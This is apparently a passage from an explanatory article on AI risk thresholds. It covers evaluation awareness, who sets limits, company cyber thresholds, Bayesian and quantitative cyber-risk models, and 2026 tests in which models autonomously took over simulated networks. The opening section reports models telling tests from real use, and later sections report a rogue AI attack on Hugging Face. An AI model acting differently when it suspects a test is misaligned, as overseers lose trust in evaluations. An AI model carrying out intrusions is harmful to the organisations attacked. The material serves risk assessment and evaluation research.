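With *b* at 60%, the ceiling is 0.68. All 12 models scored higher, so each has a cutoff that sorts more than 60% of an evenly split set correctly. But a model might not use that cutoff when it answers. For example, a model that labels almost everything a test would be wrong about nearly all the real records.

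Some of this apparent skill comes from the records themselves. The models rated records written by Claude models as more realistic than others, and who wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of real-use records. Li and colleagues also asked the models the question directly, so they didn't measure whether a model would consider it unprompted. Still, the newest model tested from each closed-source developer scored highest in its family, and those developers have since released newer ones.

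Taken literally, the 60% rule therefore probably makes every leading model's risk intolerable unless its developer has strong evidence of alignment. Much of that evidence would have to come from evaluations, which the rule puts in doubt. Some awareness of being tested may also be unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that many dangerous behaviours could occur only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

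*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends a less drastic response, which is to keep using the results but narrow the claims based on them. The 60% line seems better suited to this purpose. If a model crosses it, the developer should no longer cite good behaviour in tests as proof of good behaviour in use, but the score alone is too weak a reason to ban a release.

### Who should set the limits

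*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), published by the same five writers four months after their paper on thresholds, argues that companies should not set thresholds alone. It cites two models that were approaching their developers' own limits. Anthropic had added security measures for Claude Opus 4 after finding increased risk in some of the steps toward making a biological weapon. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an early-warning line for cyber attacks.

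Newman and colleagues welcomed Google's openness but called it "chilling" that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do. Food and drug companies don't have that freedom. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They doubt that industry bodies are independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding.

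Fully independent evidence is hard to find, however. The paper's 25-point rule follows Anthropic's, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body where Jackson has worked, was one of the two funders of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The funders advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

The article also draws on a survey of experts, very probably the one by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 78% of its 76 respondents agreed that it would be effective to have a third party set limits and to halt immediately when a model crosses one. This is weaker support than it appears, because respondents weren't asked whether outsiders would set better limits than companies, and they were told to assume that a competent regulator would enforce the measure. Only 8% of respondents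 worked in industry. Reporting safety incidents had more support, at 70% to 91%.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They saw both conflicts of interest and a lack of reliable ways to estimate risk as problems. An independent body would help only with the conflicts of interest. It would have less reason to play down a rare catastrophe, but it would face the same shortage of data and would know less about the models unless companies gave it access.

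Two companies began to do so in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

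This is a large step towards the outside checking that Newman and colleagues wanted. An evaluator inside the company can more easily notice if, for example, the testers switched uplift measures after seeing the scores. But these agreements cover access and publication, and the company still chooses the threshold.

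## How to estimate cyber risk with a Bayesian network

By late 2025, most leading AI companies had published a cyber threshold, but few included a number. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and four colleagues compared these thresholds and proposed a way to replace their wording with probabilities.

### Company thresholds in late 2025

The table simplifies the main thresholds as they stood then, and the companies may have revised them since. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

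| Company | What a model must do to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Develop working zero-day attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks |
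| Google DeepMind | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift", beyond public tools, in finding and using valuable flaws |
| Microsoft, "High" | Give a low- to medium-skilled attacker "meaningful uplift" with highly disruptive attacks |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |
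| Meta | Take over a fully patched corporate network, exploit flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find, or run long scams from start to finish |

xAI had no cyber threshold of this kind and relied on its model refusing harmful requests. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a limit.

Magic's tenfold rule is probably the easiest to test, because an evaluator can compare the cost of an attack with and without the model. The evaluator still has to establish the original cost, though, and attackers don't publish what they spend. Meta's figure of one month describes how hard a flaw is to find, but doesn't specify how often the model must find one. OpenAI's 2023 draft included a doubling of an attacker's productivity, which the company later removed. Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or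 $1 billion in damage, which gives a severity but no likelihood.

### Five criticisms

Jackson and colleagues first object that the companies' thresholds focus on novel threats, such as zero-days and fully automated attacks. A model could make ordinary fraud much more effective without crossing any of these thresholds. They recommend splitting each threshold into parts that a developer can monitor separately and connect to several kinds of attack.

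They also criticise yes/no cut-offs, under which a model just below the line counts as safe. Probabilities let a developer see how close a model is to the line and how uncertain that estimate is, but the developer still needs a cut-off to decide whether to release the model.

Jackson and colleagues find that the companies' thresholds use vague qualifiers, such as "material" or "meaningful" uplift, and baselines that shift with each new model. The Berkeley team had already raised both problems in its paper on intolerable risk.

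The fifth criticism is that companies often leave the scope of the assessment unclear. A test of the model alone may give a very different result from a test of an expert using the model. The criticism applies less to Amazon, Microsoft and Magic, which specify the attacker's skill.

### How the method works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable, or node, has a few possible states, with probabilities that add up to 1. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Jackson and colleagues propose building one in five steps:

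1. **Split the threshold into variables.** "Makes phishing more dangerous" might become the quality of messages, the number sent and the strength of email filters.
2. **Link the variables.** Researchers draw the arrows from data or from experts' knowledge of how attacks unfold.
3. **Set the probabilities.** The evidence can include benchmarks, red-teaming, records of past attacks and expert judgement.
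4. **Update on new evidence.** When a test result or an incident changes what is known about one node, software recalculates the others.
5. **Check the result.** Researchers ask whether the arrows match known patterns of attack, whether any important variable is missing, and whether the network would have predicted recent incidents from the data available beforehand.

In the third step, researchers treat each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts the chance of success at 30%, and researchers give this estimate the weight of 20 observations, equivalent to 6 successes in 20 attempts. If they then observe 20 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is 26 out of 60, or 43%. With more real data, the expert's estimate matters less.

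The fifth step is the hardest because nobody has a set of confirmed "intolerable" cases to test the network against. The network's estimates can match the judgment of every expert consulted and still be wrong if the experts share a mistake.

### A small network with invented numbers

Suppose that 20% of phishing messages are as good as an expert's. Recipients act on 10% of those and on 2% of the rest. The overall success rate is

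$$0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.02 = 0.036$$

or 3.6%. A new model then raises the share of expert-level messages to 70%:

$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.02 = 0.076$$

The success rate is now 7.6%. Whether that is intolerable depends on the limit:

| Limit | Result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate above 5% | 7.6% | Yes |
| Success rate above 10% | 7.6% | No |
| Rate at least doubles | 2.1 times | Yes |
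| Rate rises by at least 5 points | 4 points | No |

In this network, the rate would reach 10% only if every message were expert-level, so no improvement in message quality could push the rate above the 10% limit. A regulator who chose that limit would rule out a positive result before any test.

None of the four limits accounts for the number of messages, either. If attackers send 100,000 messages, the model increases the number that succeed from 3,600 to 7,600. If it also lets them send twice as many, 15,200 succeed, more than four times the original number. If it triples the number of messages without improving them, successes rise to 10,800 while the success rate stays at 3.6%. A threshold for harm therefore needs a node for the number of messages.

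The same network can run backwards, from outcome to cause, which Jackson and colleagues call diagnostic reasoning. The share of successful messages that are expert-level rises from 56% (2 out of every 3.6) before the new model to 92% afterwards. A defender who learned this would put more effort into catching well-written messages.

Analysts can also vary one number at a time to see which affects the result most. If recipients might act on 5% to 20% of expert-level messages, the new success rate could be between 4.1% and 14.6%. That range includes both the 5% and the 10% limits, so a better estimate of how often recipients act would help more than a more elaborate diagram.

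### The phishing case study

Jackson and colleagues tried the method on phishing. Their sample threshold is crossed when a model changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or causes a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. They concede that this wording shares some of the faults they found in the companies' thresholds.

The researchers chose four variables for attackers: realistic content, personal targeting, automation, and the volume and scope of attacks. Each has a matching variable for defence. They then listed the evidence that could be used to set the value of each variable. For automation, this includes tests of a model's ability to plan and use tools, and the price of criminal AI services. For defence, it includes the time needed to contain an attack and the cost of implementing a safeguard.

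Data already exist for some of these variables. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Lohn and Jackson had assumed only 30% for expert-level messages in their 2022 model. With 54% and 12% in the small network above, the success rate rises from about 20% to 41%, which crosses all four limits in the table. The shares of expert-level messages are still invented, and a click does less harm than a stolen password.

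An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. These two counts can't show how much of the increase is due to AI, so the paper calls for baselines from before and after the release of popular AI systems.

AI also helps defenders. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without flagging any legitimate ones. Other detectors also scored above 90%, but many are expensive to run or easy for a determined attacker to fool. The laboratory scores are therefore a poor guide to how many phishing messages reach inboxes at an ordinary company.

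Jackson and colleagues conclude that the largest future risks include personalised attacks sent in bulk through social media, and scams that combine email, texts and phone calls. Developers would miss much of this risk if they tested only their own platforms.

The case study ends with a diagram in which variables such as the model's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram is only illustrative, and the paper doesn't give the strength of the links, calculate a probability of crossing the threshold or choose a limit. Because opening an email is an early step in an attack, the diagram would need more nodes before it could estimate harm. The authors found plenty of information for small trial networks but no standard way to turn a test score into a probability, which is the main obstacle to using the method.

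### Limitations and alternatives

Jackson and colleagues considered three other methods. Rating risk with labels such as "high" and "medium" is too coarse to show small changes. A fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, is hard to update as AI changes. Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to produce a range of outcomes, usually needs more historical data than exists.

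Researchers have used Bayesian networks where records are scarce, for example to study ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants. Experts can supply estimates where data is missing, but experts on AI and cyber attacks often disagree. Reports from security companies may also exaggerate threats that their products address. Analysts also need to update the network regularly, for example by adding arrows when attackers change their methods.

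Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much risk people should accept. The paper notes that victims of a cyber attack usually had no say in releasing the model that helped the attacker.

### The December 2025 risk models

A month earlier, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI had published networks with numbers in them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated

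$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

They measured harm in dollars. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains that this should eventually support claims such as 90% confidence that a model above a certain score would lead to expected damage of over $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that estimate directly with a risk threshold.

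An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, so small improvements compound. For example, an attack with six steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds 26% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 53% of the time.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each number for a world without useful AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered this question for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, a language model answered as five different experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

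In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm, and a model that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. None of the four factors was consistently the most important.

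In the one scenario that both estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the language model did, in places more than ten times larger. The eight other results may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but published them so that critics could point to the specific estimates they dispute. The Berkeley case study gives no such estimates.

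One objection is that a few benchmarks are weak evidence about real attacks. Both benchmarks test technical tasks, not social engineering (manipulating people). Yet amateur phishing showed the largest increase in harm from the AI of the time. That result may be right, but it depends on the estimator's general beliefs about AI and hardly at all on the benchmark scores. The risk models also treat each step as a complete success or failure, leave out defenders' use of AI, and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards.

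Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. In the December paper, the best model solved 55% of Cybench. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score. A network that relies on Cybench can't distinguish that model from a much stronger one.

### Did 2026 make the unlikely attack likely?

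One of Meta's scenarios is the automated takeover of a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues called this a "low-probability, high-impact" event and used it to argue that companies were watching for the wrong things. Their own introduction reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in 2025.

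Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

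These simulations had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into working attacks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding new flaws was less clear. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic's programme to secure important software had also greatly increased spending on the search for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library.

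The Frontier Model Forum has argued that recent models follow long-term trends rather than making a sudden jump. Its example is a forecast for a general software-engineering benchmark, which is weaker evidence about cyber attacks than an index built from about 15 cyber benchmarks. Even if the Forum is right, models that improve steadily can still cross a threshold.

Forlini (2026) covers the July break-in at Hugging Face in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The break-in showed that such attacks now happen outside simulations, but one breach isn't enough to establish how often they would succeed against the best defences.

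The most direct test so far came on December 1. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards off, so the public versions might not do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

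The Berkeley method offers a way to judge how much this result should change the January view. Suppose an evaluator had put the chance that such a model could take over a truly well-defended network at 5%. Suppose also that a model with that ability would solve Zero Energy 95% of the time, and that a model without it would still do so 30% of the time because nobody is fighting back. The new estimate is

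$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 14\%$$

If the simulation had active defenders, and a model without the ability could solve it only 2% of the time, the same success would raise the estimate to 71%. Another 12 runs of the existing test would add little by comparison, because none of them would include defenders. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a perfect score can leave so much doubt.

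The January description was reasonable for the models of the time, but by December planners could no longer safely rely on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." The criticism that companies focused too much on novel threats is therefore much less convincing now. Ordinary phishing still deserves attention, but Meta was right to set a threshold for automated takeover before models came close to it.
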